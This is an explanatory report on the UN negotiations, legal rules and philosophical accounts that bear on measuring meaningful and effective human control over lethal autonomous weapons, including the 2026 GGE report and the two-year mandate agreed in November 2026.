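# International measures of meaningful and effective human control over lethal autonomous weapons

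## Autonomous weapons and the two reasons for keeping a human in control

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator doing so. Some warships have guns that shoot down incoming missiles in this way, and some armed forces have munitions that circle over an area for hours and dive on whatever matches a stored description. Governments have met at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 to discuss limits on such weapons. They agree that people must keep control and judgement over them, but have not agreed on a measure of how much control is enough. In November 2026 they gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally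 binding.

### How a weapon selects its own target

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how these weapons select and strike targets. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or radio signals, for example, and its software compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, such as the radar signature of one kind of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon has chosen only a general description of the target, and usually cannot tell in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

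A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a footstep sets them off without further action by the people who laid them. A missile that steers itself to a target a person has already chosen is not autonomous in this sense, because only the steering is automatic.

The definition that states have worked out is similar. The *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS in Geneva, covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still meet the definition if a person set its target parameters. It can also meet the definition if it only damages objects, so the word "lethal" excludes very little.

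On 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its final report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how to read the final version of the definition. According to the United Nations transcript, the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished two ways of instructing a weapon. Personnel can select a particular enemy formation themselves, or give the weapon a category of target and let it determine which objects to strike. Giving it a category does not take the weapon outside the definition.

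Meeting the definition does not make a weapon illegal. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a civil-society account of the September 2025 talks, records several delegations stressing that defining these weapons is separate from deciding which ones to prohibit.

The human role varies a good deal from weapon to weapon. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) adapts a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The last column gives the shorthand used in most of the debate.

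| Level | What the software does | What the human does | Shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects nothing | Selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop |
| 2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which one to attack | In the loop |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | In the loop |
| 4 | Selects and engages targets | Supervises, and can override or abort | On the loop |
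| 5 | Selects and attacks within goals set beforehand | Nothing further after activation | Out of the loop |

The definition of LAWS covers levels 4 and 5. Even at level 5, a person has decided to launch the weapon, and the ICRC insists that this makes the attack a human decision for which humans are accountable. The levels differ in when the person decides and how specifically. At level 1, someone looks at a particular target just before firing, while at level 5, someone has decided earlier and in general terms. The scale does not measure how carefully people decide. A planner who spends two days on a level 5 mission may consider it more carefully than an operator who approves a level 3 target every few seconds.

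### Three rules of war, and the one that needs a judgement of value

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how armed conflict is fought, already applies to all these weapons. Three of its rules come up often in the debate.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and wounded or surrendering soldiers are protected too. A tank or a military radar is a military objective by its nature. A hotel can become one while enemy troops sleep in it, if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, and it becomes a civilian object again when they leave.

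Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

The rule of precautions in attack requires people to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time, given both humanitarian and military considerations. In the ICRC's view, using a weapon that acts too fast for anyone to stop does not excuse an attacker from these duties, and the rule may require a different weapon if it would leave time to intervene and so reduce civilian harm.

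Part of a proportionality assessment is arithmetic, such as estimating how many people are in a building, which software can do. Gillard (2018), writing for the think tank Chatham House, breaks the assessment into steps: identifying the expected harm, assigning a weight to it, then balancing that against the weight of the military advantage. Assigning the weights is difficult because deaths and military advantage have no common unit. If a strike on a radar would probably kill three people in the house next door, no sensor reading can determine how many deaths the loss of that radar would justify.

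Fenrick (2009), in *Applying IHL Targeting Rules to Practical Situations*, found no general agreement on the relative values of civilian life and military gain, and proposed that interested parties work through case studies together to clarify them. Gillard calls "excessive" a wide but not indeterminate standard, so some answers are plainly wrong. Among the remaining answers, somebody has to make a value judgement about how much a life counts against a military gain. The ICRC extends the point to distinction, whose definitions also require assessments that no formula can wholly replace.

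With an autonomous weapon, all of this has to happen before activation, when nobody knows yet what the strike will be. The ICRC concludes that the user must instead assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active. It treats each of those strikes as an attack that begins at activation, but concedes that views differ on where an attack starts and stops. The disagreement matters in practice because a commander who is allowed to treat a day of strikes as one attack can count their combined military advantage.

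### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. After informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, the parties created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of government delegations, and it can only make recommendations to the parties, who make the decisions. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair says that the GGE's latest round involved 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 and ended in a report that includes a requirement of control and human judgement.

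The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any single nation can block a proposal, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) points out. In October 2026, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, supported a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. At the CCW meeting in November, where consensus was required, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate" in the experts' new mandate, and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

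The chair of the GGE had described the same constraint to delegates in September, saying that the report could contain only "what we collectively can agree to" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026 transcript). Any minimum level of human control will likewise enter a CCW instrument only if the states that build autonomous weapons accept it. The mandate now runs through 2027 and 2028, and Anews notes that the General Assembly remains a possible alternative forum.

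### A moral decision and an answerable person

Advocates of human control over autonomous weapons want it for two different reasons. The first is that killing someone raises a moral question, which a person should decide. On this view, a machine that matches sensor readings to a target profile is not a moral agent, and leaving the decision to it offends the dignity of the person it kills. The human in control must therefore understand what the attack will do, weigh it, and be able to refuse. Amoroso and Tamburrini call the human in this role a "moral agency enactor". From here on, *meaningful control* means that a human in this role decides the moral question in a use of force.

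The other reason is that someone must answer for an unlawful attack. IHL imposes duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and the experts' 2025 draft adds that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Suppose a weapon hits a school, and no one chose that strike, could have foreseen it or had the means to stop it. The result may be a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. For this purpose, the human must be someone the law can hold liable, which Amoroso and Tamburrini call an "accountability attractor". *Effective control* will mean human agency that makes such liability possible.

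No treaty defines "meaningful" and "effective" in this way, and many writers use the two words interchangeably. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the campaign coalition delivered to the experts in March, used one phrase for both reasons by making meaningful human control a condition of accountability. Amoroso and Tamburrini also use the phrase for both, and for the human's role as a fail-safe who stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. They add that its precise content was far from settled when they wrote. "Effective control" also has narrower meanings in international law, such as the test of whether a state directed an armed group closely enough to be responsible for what the group did.

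### Measures, thresholds and proxies

To compare weapons, states would need something to measure. Car tyres illustrate the terms involved. A *measure* (or metric) is a defined quantity or test that different assessors can apply to the same thing and then compare their results. Tread depth in millimetres is a measure because two inspectors with the same gauge will get about the same reading. A *threshold* is the lowest value that the rules allow, which many countries set at 1.6 millimetres for cars. The rule is meant to ensure grip on wet roads, but an inspector in a car park cannot observe grip, so tread depth serves as a *proxy*, an observable stand-in for it.

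The time an operator takes before approving a strike can be a misleading proxy for deliberation, because an operator can sit in front of a screen for a full minute without considering the target.

### Three uses of force to test a measure against

Three uses of force will serve as test cases throughout. They differ in speed, kind of target and what the human does. A good measure should give a sensible result for each.

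**Use A is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles.** The gun detects and tracks a missile and fires without an order, while a crew member watches and can stop it. This is level 4, and the Phalanx gun on American warships is an example. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers five kilometres in about 17 seconds, so a crew that had to approve each burst might lose the ship. The targets are military by nature, and the surroundings are usually clear of civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini find defensive systems of this type hardly problematic, ethically or legally. Most of the human judgement goes into the decision to switch the gun to automatic, because a veto is of limited use when the crew has only seconds to use it.

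**Use B: a loitering munition that searches an area for radar vehicles.** An officer marks out an area, sets a time limit and launches the munition, which patrols for hours and dives on a vehicle that fits its target profile. This is level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a real example, the Harpy NG. Radars, like missiles, are military objectives by nature, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that restricting autonomous weapons to such objects significantly lowers the risk of striking something civilian. The radar vehicle will still be a lawful target three hours after launch, but it may park beside a clinic, or civilians may walk into the area. The officer's judgement of proportionality at launch will then be out of date, and nobody will be in a position to make a new one.

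**Use C: an officer who approves targets from a software-generated list of people.** Software analyses data on a population and lists people as potential targets. The officer accepts or rejects each one, and other personnel carry out the attacks with ordinary weapons. Formally, nothing in this process is autonomous because a person approves every target, as at level 3. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI therefore lists decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons.

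The officer in use C nevertheless has the hardest judgement of the three to make, because a person's legal status can depend on intent. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A civilian who steals them for personal gain remains protected from attack, but one who does so to help the enemy loses that protection for as long as the participation lasts. An officer with a long list and little time may not investigate intent. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, can reduce the officer's approval to a formality. A measure that recorded only whether a human had approved each attack would still rate use C above the ship's gun.

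## What states have agreed about human control, and what they have left unmeasured

States can hold each other to a measure of control only if it is based on wording they have all accepted. In the report it adopted on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, the GGE called for "control and human judgement" over LAWS. This is the latest agreed wording, which has changed several times since 2013.

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

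Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, the year before the Geneva talks began. Many governments took up the phrase, but the GGE never adopted it.

The group's first attempt was a set of guiding principles, agreed in 2018 and extended in 2019. Under these principles, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The group called the human role "human-machine interaction", a term that could cover anything from writing the software to pressing the button. States still cite the 2019 report in arguments. In September 2026 the United States cited its conclusion that the rules on attack apply through a responsible chain of human command. It also cited the principle that people make legal judgements in good faith, on the information they have at the time.

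From 2024 the group worked on the rolling text. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a version from November 2024 that already treated human control and judgement as essential. By 18 December 2025 the wording was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Sweden and Belgium later reminded the group that this was a compromise for states that had wanted "meaningful human control". The United States disliked "context-appropriate" unless the text explained it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Article 36 defended the draft in 2025, arguing that it spelled out what the concept covered rather than imposing the phrase as a blanket obligation.

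The July 2026 draft used "human judgement and control", without "context-appropriate". In August the chair proposed putting "control" before "judgement", and delegates argued about the change for most of 1 September. The United Nations transcribes these meetings by automatic speech recognition and does not treat the transcripts as official records. They contain errors (LAWS usually appears as "laws" and sometimes as "loss"), so the positions below are paraphrases.

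### The December draft, item by item

The December draft by the GGE on LAWS begins its passage on control by stating that context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to keep the use and effects of LAWS lawful. It then lists measures states should take during use, steps before deployment, and accountability duties.

The table rates each item by whether two assessors with the same records or test results should reach the same answer, either directly or through a proxy. The ratings are not part of the draft.

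| Item in the December 2025 draft | Rating | What an assessor could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Not measurable as written | Nothing, until states define "appropriate" |
| Responsible chain of command | Measurable | Orders naming who may authorise, change or stop an attack |
| Legal assessment by a human | By proxy | The written assessment, the time spent, the information at hand |
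| Due regard for ethical considerations | Not measurable | No agreed evidence |
| Effects that users can anticipate and control | By proxy | The gap between predicted and actual effects in trials |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Measurable | Settings entered before launch |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Measurable | The same settings |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Measurable, given a definition of "significant" | Software design and logs |
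| Timely deactivation, or self-destruction | Measurable, given a definition of "timely" | Seconds from the stop command to a harmless weapon |
| Defined perimeter, and military objects only | Measurable | Map coordinates and target profiles |
| Legal review of the weapon | Measurable | Whether a review took place, though its quality needs a proxy |
| Testing and training, so that people understand the weapon | By proxy | Test reports and operators' examination results |
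| Steps against biased data and automation bias | By proxy | Error rates, and how often operators accept wrong recommendations |
| Responsibility stays with people | Not measurable | None, because this is a legal principle |
| Understandable interfaces and instructions | By proxy | Operators' mistakes in exercises |
| Effective internal investigation of incidents | Partly measurable | The share of reported incidents that led to an investigation |

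Most of the measurable items are weapon settings or documents on file. Where an item depends on what a person understood or weighed, an assessor can measure it only indirectly, if at all. For the loitering munition in use B, an inspector could read the patrol area and time limit from the settings, but could not tell from them whether the officer had considered the clinic beside the road.

Under the December draft, states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limits. On 3 September the chair told delegates that understanding is hard to ensure, so under the revised text states should ensure only that the weapon *can* be understood (United Nations transcript). The requirement now applies to the weapon and its manual, which are easier to inspect than an operator's understanding.

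Even the measurable items have no values attached. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC said on 1 September that the measures set no specific thresholds, such as a maximum area or time. It was defending the list against states that wanted to weaken it, and was trying to show that the measures were already flexible. But the lack of thresholds leaves a gap for anyone who has to compare two weapons. A munition confined to ten square kilometres for an hour would meet the requirement of limits on area and duration, and so would one that searched ten thousand square kilometres for a month, if its users maintained that they could anticipate its effects.

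States also disagree on whether the required amount of control can change with the situation. Stop Killer Robots argued that the same level, sufficient control, should always be required, and that only the measures for reaching it should vary. Denmark held that the appropriate level of human involvement depends heavily on context. Sri Lanka feared that armed forces would cite context to lower the level during combat, and asked for a fixed minimum.

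### The one item that is a plain count

The limit on the number of engagements is the simplest item on the list because it is a whole number. In August, the chair proposed deleting it, explaining that the text already mentioned the scale of the operation and that delegations did not agree on the need for more.

Turkey supported the deletion, arguing that a number fixed in advance makes little sense when many platforms operate together. Italy objected that the limit would not be an effective form of control and could lead to more systems. For example, a force limited to two strikes per munition could do as much damage as one allowed ten by launching five times as many munitions. This is a serious objection to a limit per weapon, but a limit on strikes across the whole operation would address it.

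Ireland, Portugal, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted to keep the limit on the number of engagements. Ireland called it one of the few concrete limits on how long a weapon can operate on a single human decision. Norway accepted that the term "scale" covered it in principle, but thought that requiring new authorisation after a set number of engagements was a very practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intentions.

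### Whether the measures are compulsory

The ICRC, Ireland, Belgium and Bangladesh wanted the measures to be compulsory, with the details varying from case to case, because a state that scores badly on an optional measure has broken no commitment. Israel proposed the words "where appropriate", South Korea treated the list as examples, and Australia said it could not accept wording that required the measures in all circumstances. The chair responded by leaving out "must" and "should". Norway thought this clever because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

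The United States preferred a longer list of options, but it named three things it considers always necessary under the rules on attack: using LAWS within a responsible chain of command, assessing the anticipated effects, and taking measures to limit civilian harm. In its view, how thorough each has to be depends on what is feasible, including how much time there is. It treated the ability to deactivate a weapon or intervene in its operation separately, because these are sometimes not feasible at all.

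Those three are probably the safest starting point for drafting a measure, because a state that opposes a control standard has said it considers them unavoidable, and the ICRC's list contains close equivalents. But they have a weakness as a basis for comparison. If feasibility determines how much assessment is enough, a state can defend a ten-second assessment by saying it had only ten seconds.

### What the text lost before adoption

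Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty and took part in the talks, called the adopted report "significantly watered down". It says that references to design and development and to ethical considerations were cut, as were the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also says the report refers only to IHL, where earlier versions referred to international law as a whole.

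The four technical terms were not in the December draft, appeared in the July draft, and were dropped from the adopted report. In August the ICRC argued that they helped put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Mexico saw them as foundations for human control and accountability (United Nations transcript). On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not accept them as agreed terms of IHL, and added clarifications to try to keep them in the text. That afternoon Chile complained that explainability no longer ranked with the other three (United Nations transcript).

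This cut was a large loss for measurement, because three of the four properties can be tested. Reliability can be measured as the failure rate over many trials under stated conditions. Testers can score predictability by asking users to forecast what a weapon will do and comparing the forecasts with what it does. They can check traceability by having an investigator try to reconstruct from the records who set which parameter and what the weapon then did. Explainability is harder to test, because software can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it chose the target.

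A drafter can still use the prohibitions to argue for evidence about reliability. The December draft prohibits the use of LAWS if users cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack, and the chair's draft of 3 September still had prohibitions in this part of the text. Nobody can anticipate the effects of an unreliable weapon, so a state that accepts such a prohibition will find it hard to refuse all evidence about reliability. There is no similar argument for traceability, which matters mostly after an attack, for establishing who was responsible.

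In a brief reference to ethics, the December draft said that a human should assess legal obligations within the chain of command, with "due regard for ethical considerations". Italy wanted to keep this wording. Israel thought the item mixed too many concepts, and the United Arab Emirates was flexible but did not want ethics to become a source of new legal duties. This vague wording came closest to recognising the first reason for human control, that a person should decide the moral question. Another passage in the December draft leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. This is the Martens Clause, a long-standing formula in the law of war, which Armenia welcomed in the September text. It gives some support to the moral reason for human control, but it does not require anyone to make a decision.

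The change in the reference to law affects the second reason, liability. Portugal had argued for "applicable international law" because individuals and states answer for violations under international criminal law and the law of state responsibility, which also apply in war. The United States suggested "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict" instead, and on 3 September the chair took up similar language from the preamble of the CCW. Norway and Australia both read the American phrase as wider than IHL, but Human Rights Watch reads the adopted report as limited to IHL. Readers can check the exact wording in the official text, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

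The chair also removed a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully. He said that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty for some states, and that "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria, New Zealand, Cuba and Chile regretted the removal. This change and the cut to design and development leave the text mainly about use. An important exception is the legal review of new weapons, which was still in the text when delegates met on 4 September.

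### Why the order of the words mattered

In "human judgement and control", "human" applies to both nouns, whereas "control and human judgement" leaves room for a weapon's automatic limits to count as control, such as software that stops a munition from leaving its patrol area. The chair said that several delegations had found it unclear to put "human" directly before "control". To balance the change in wording, he proposed a sentence under which humans exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from an attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with IHL.

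The United States welcomed the new order. It said that the group had never agreed on the term "human control" and that weapons have for decades contained automated controls that carry out human judgements about the law. Israel was concerned that people would read the old phrase as a demand for continuous supervision. In its view, people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful, but that the judgement must stay human.

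Singapore thought the chair's edits went in the right direction. Canada preferred the old order but would accept the new one if the added sentence stayed, because that sentence gave people the task of deciding how much control was necessary. Turkey could accept indirect control but asked the chair to restore an earlier assurance that the text did not imply constant direct human control.

On the other side, Portugal worried that the new order would allow control without a human in the loop. Pakistan thought it suggested that a machine could control itself, and argued that the term should be "human control" because people set the area, the duration and the target profile. China also wanted to restore the old order and called human control the core of the provision, although it objected to listing limits on duration and area. Panama said that the group existed because of concern about weapons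 operating without human control, and that human control was needed to establish who is legally responsible for a violation. Sri Lanka gave both reasons for human control. It argued that putting judgement first makes control a way of enforcing moral and legal reasoning. It also said that criminal liability depends on intent and knowledge, and that if control becomes a technical exercise, it is very hard to attribute an algorithm's failure to a commander.

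The United States and Israel found the determination required by the chair's added sentence too strict, because the law does not demand a specific finding of legality for each use. Norway and Pakistan found it too weak, because one decision before launch could satisfy it. Norway pointed to the duty of constant care, which calls for a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan distinguished care from capacity, arguing that a commander can act with great care before launch and still have no means of affecting what the weapon does next.

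Ireland proposed a replacement that allowed indirect control and explicitly did not require constant direct control. However people exercised control, they would have to keep the judgement needed to determine that the effects would be lawful, and the capacity to act on that judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Ireland reasoned that a decision made before launch means less as time passes. The ICRC saw the proposal as reflecting its own view of the law, which does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of each attack.

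Most of the disagreement was over the word "throughout". Singapore objected that nobody could step in during an air defence engagement that lasts a few seconds, and Finland objected that every weapon has a point after which no one can call off the attack. Norway replied that the sentence meant only that, if the law requires a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply the result at that moment. The United States proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible".

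Under the chair's sentence, the officer who launches the munition in use B needs a sound prediction and limits on area and time, and an assessor would look at the officer's records and the munition's settings. Under Ireland's version, the assessor would also test whether a command reaches the munition in its third hour, after civilians have moved in beside the radar. The two versions differ much less for the ship's gun in use A, because the crew can switch the gun off between attacks but can do very little during one. The paragraphs cover only LAWS, and the officer in use C who approves targets from a list is not using such a weapon, so neither word order would give that officer more time.

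Delegates discussed the wording in informal evening meetings on 2 and 3 September, and the new order remained. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

Some states that accepted the shared wording also deny that human control is a legal requirement in its own right. On 1 September Turkey argued that human control is not a rule of customary law, which needs both consistent state practice and a belief among states that the practice is legally required. Australia regards control and human judgement as a means of complying with IHL, with no separate legal status. Shortly before adoption, Turkey put on record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and that the report creates no new obligations (United Nations transcript). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the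 Dutch foreign minister as announcing that 128 states had reached consensus, but such a consensus is compatible with reservations like Turkey's. If a weapon scored poorly on a measure of control, these states could accept the score and still deny that anyone had broken the law. The assessor would also have to show that the lack of control led to a breach of the rules on distinction, proportionality or precautions.

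### The two-year mandate of November 2026

Before the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol to the CCW. By September, 76 states had expressed support for negotiations, including a majority (70) of the convention's 128 parties. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

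On 21 November the parties settled on two years instead, and left the experts to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Anews quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the parties have a mandate to "elaborate", but Yeni Şafak reports that they chose the verb "develop".

States disputed the word "negotiate" because it affected what they would commit to by taking part. Negotiating implies bargaining over a text that the participants expect to adopt. Turkey had said in September that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. A state with that view can help to "develop" something without giving up its position. France, which was ready to accept the September draft, also reminded delegates that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

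The previous mandate also used the word "elaborate". Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that the previous Review Conference, in December 2021, agreed to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" over ten days in 2022. The report says Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking a stronger mandate. The 2026 decision goes further because it calls for an instrument by a deadline, but it leaves the legal force as open as before. Nakamitsu said that the path to a binding instrument was "not closed", and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The conference's president expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate. Neither account of the mandate mentions measures of human control or thresholds for it, so any state that wants them in the instrument will have to propose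 them.

The General Assembly has followed the subject separately, and states held open informal consultations in 2025 after its resolution 79/62. A draft resolution put to its First Committee later that year (A/C.1/80/L.41) encourages further exchanges on legal, technological, humanitarian and security questions, and on the ethical questions that the experts in Geneva dropped a year later. In October 2026 the committee went further and called for negotiations. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, but 163 of the UN's 193 members were in favour.

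## Separating moral judgement from attributable liability

States have agreed on "control and human judgement" without settling whether the human is there to make a moral judgement or to bear liability. To separate these roles, an assessor can ask whether a person who understood the likely harm, and had the power to refuse, decided that it was acceptable. The assessor can then ask whether a court or a military authority could hold someone liable if the same attack was unlawful. The answers can differ, since an officer who signs in advance for everything a weapon does that day is answerable for strikes that nobody has thought about.

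Many writers treat moral judgement and attributable liability as parts of a single requirement. Article 36 (2016) lists timely human judgement and accountability as separate elements of meaningful human control. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, follows the philosopher Peter Asaro in arguing that whoever starts a lethal attack should have time to deliberate, be trained and well informed, and be accountable for the decision. If a measure combines all these elements into one score, a high mark for accountability can hide the fact that nobody had time to deliberate.

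### A targeting dilemma, worked through

A person faces a moral dilemma when strong moral reasons support each of two options, and choosing either means giving up something important. In targeting, the choice is often between destroying a valuable target and sparing civilians who may be next to it.

Suppose an enemy radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles has parked beside a house. If it survives the night, it will probably help to shoot down an aircraft and its crew. Analysts think there is a 60 per cent chance that the house is empty, a 30 per cent chance that four people are inside, and a 10 per cent chance that twenty people are sheltering there. A strike would kill everyone in the house. The expected number of deaths is:

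(0.6 × 0) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.1 × 20) = 3.2

The strike will most likely kill nobody, and most of the 3.2 expected deaths come from the small chance of killing twenty people. The officer has to decide whether one chance in ten of killing twenty people is worse than the certainty of killing two, which has the same average. The officer also has to decide how much danger the aircrew should accept to spare strangers. Another hour of surveillance might show that the house is empty, but the radar might drive away in the meantime.

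The rule of proportionality excludes the extremes. Between them, the officer may lawfully either strike or hold fire, and meaningful control reserves this choice for a person.

To establish liability, an investigator needs other facts, such as who had authority over the strike, what that person knew or should have known, and whether they could have stopped it. The investigator may find all of this in the records without learning whether or how the officer weighed the deaths against the radar.

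Miller (2025), a philosopher, describes a harder version, in which a single attacker approaches with civilians close by and only an autonomous weapon can react fast enough. The crew can press the override button, but cannot reach an informed judgement in time. Firing will probably harm some of the civilians, and letting a real attacker through would kill far more. Miller thinks the right answer may vary between settings, and that commanders could sometimes justify using the weapon if they had planned for the situation. Any moral judgement then has to come before the attack. Devitt's proposal of "advance control directives" also relies on earlier decisions, and is meant to secure both moral and legal responsibility.

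### How three accounts divide the human's role

Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to fill three roles in every use of a weapon. The role of "fail-safe actor" comes from the rules protecting civilians. Testers have tricked image-recognition software into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person would notice at once, so a weapon with a better overall record than soldiers might still need a human check. The role of "accountability attractor" comes from international criminal law, which punishes people only if they acted with intent or knowledge. The role of "moral agency enactor" comes from the protection of human dignity.

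In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Davidovic (2023) distinguishes five purposes of human control and argues that each calls for a different arrangement. If the purpose is safety, evidence about errors should determine which decisions people make, and it may show that they should decide only on deployment. If the purpose is to have someone responsible, an institution has more freedom, and even an arbitrary assignment can work if it is clear. Dignity, on most accounts, requires a human to be the final link before a death. The other two purposes are to let the people affected by a decision understand and challenge it, and to maintain trust in an institution. The appearance of control may be enough to maintain trust, so an operator with a screen but no influence could serve that purpose.

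*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it results from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this process to include the weapon and the people around it, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

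The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of people, and to the relevant facts. The test is how the system would behave in hypothetical cases. It would register children at the target if and only if they were there, and it would behave differently if the commander's reasons changed. Good past results do not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Most of the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow, so the software learned to look for snow and would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

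The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably blame them for its effects. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because they chose to drink beforehand.

| Account | Closest to meaningful control | Closest to effective control | Fits neither well |
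|---|---|---|---|
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Moral agency enactor | Accountability attractor | Fail-safe actor |
| Davidovic | Morality and dignity | Responsibility and accountability | Safety, consent, institutional stability |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking | Tracing | |

Apart from moral judgement and liability, the main purpose of human control is to prevent errors. Someone who aborts a strike because the supposed tank is a school bus corrects a factual mistake without having to weigh one life against another. An automatic cut-off that caught the same mistake would protect the children equally well, though it would not provide a moral decision or an accountable person.

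The categories in the middle columns also match only loosely. The accountability attractor is narrower than effective control because it covers the criminal guilt of individuals but not compensation. Davidovic's category is wider because it includes moral blame. She adds that accountability sometimes requires only an explanation of why a system chose one option over another, which software may be able to give, whereas responsibility requires a person.

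A weapon can track human reasons without being under meaningful control, because the reasons may be those of a designer or a legislator. It could follow a rule a ministry wrote years earlier, without anyone considering the particular strike. The reasons can also be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who gains an advantage by using a weapon he or she knows cannot comply with the law. In their view, the attack meets both the tracking and tracing conditions, and the commander is clearly guilty.

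Veluwenkamp (2022) thinks the word "reasons" is ambiguous here. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she expects rain has a *motivating* reason. If it stays dry, she had no *normative* reason (a fact that actually counts in favour of taking it). Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, and on that reading the guilty commander's weapon would presumably fail the test. But an assessor who wants to know whether a person decided the moral question should count the commander's decision, because people can decide such questions badly. A high score for meaningful control would then show that someone made a choice, but would not be evidence that the choice was right.

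Tracing requires more than legal liability, which can fall on people who understood very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that *strict liability*, under which someone must pay for harm even if they were not at fault, requires only a fairly simple causal link. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

Miller also pairs the words "meaningful" and "effective", but distinguishes them differently. He says that "meaningful" control can narrowly mean effective control, which requires the operator to know the technology and be competent to use it. More widely, it can mean control that leads to morally correct actions, or at least control by a morally responsible person. By "effective" he means that the control works, and someone can have such control without being legally liable for anything.

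### Dignity and the freedom to hold fire

The usual argument from dignity is that even in war an attacker must recognise the target as a person, which a machine cannot do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that when an autonomous weapon launches an attack, in a basic sense no one decides whether the target should live or die. The philosopher Susanne Burri answered that a robot following its algorithms shows no disrespect to its target, just as a lion shows none to its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this reduces the decision to checking whether a target is legitimate, and leaves out the value of the target's life.

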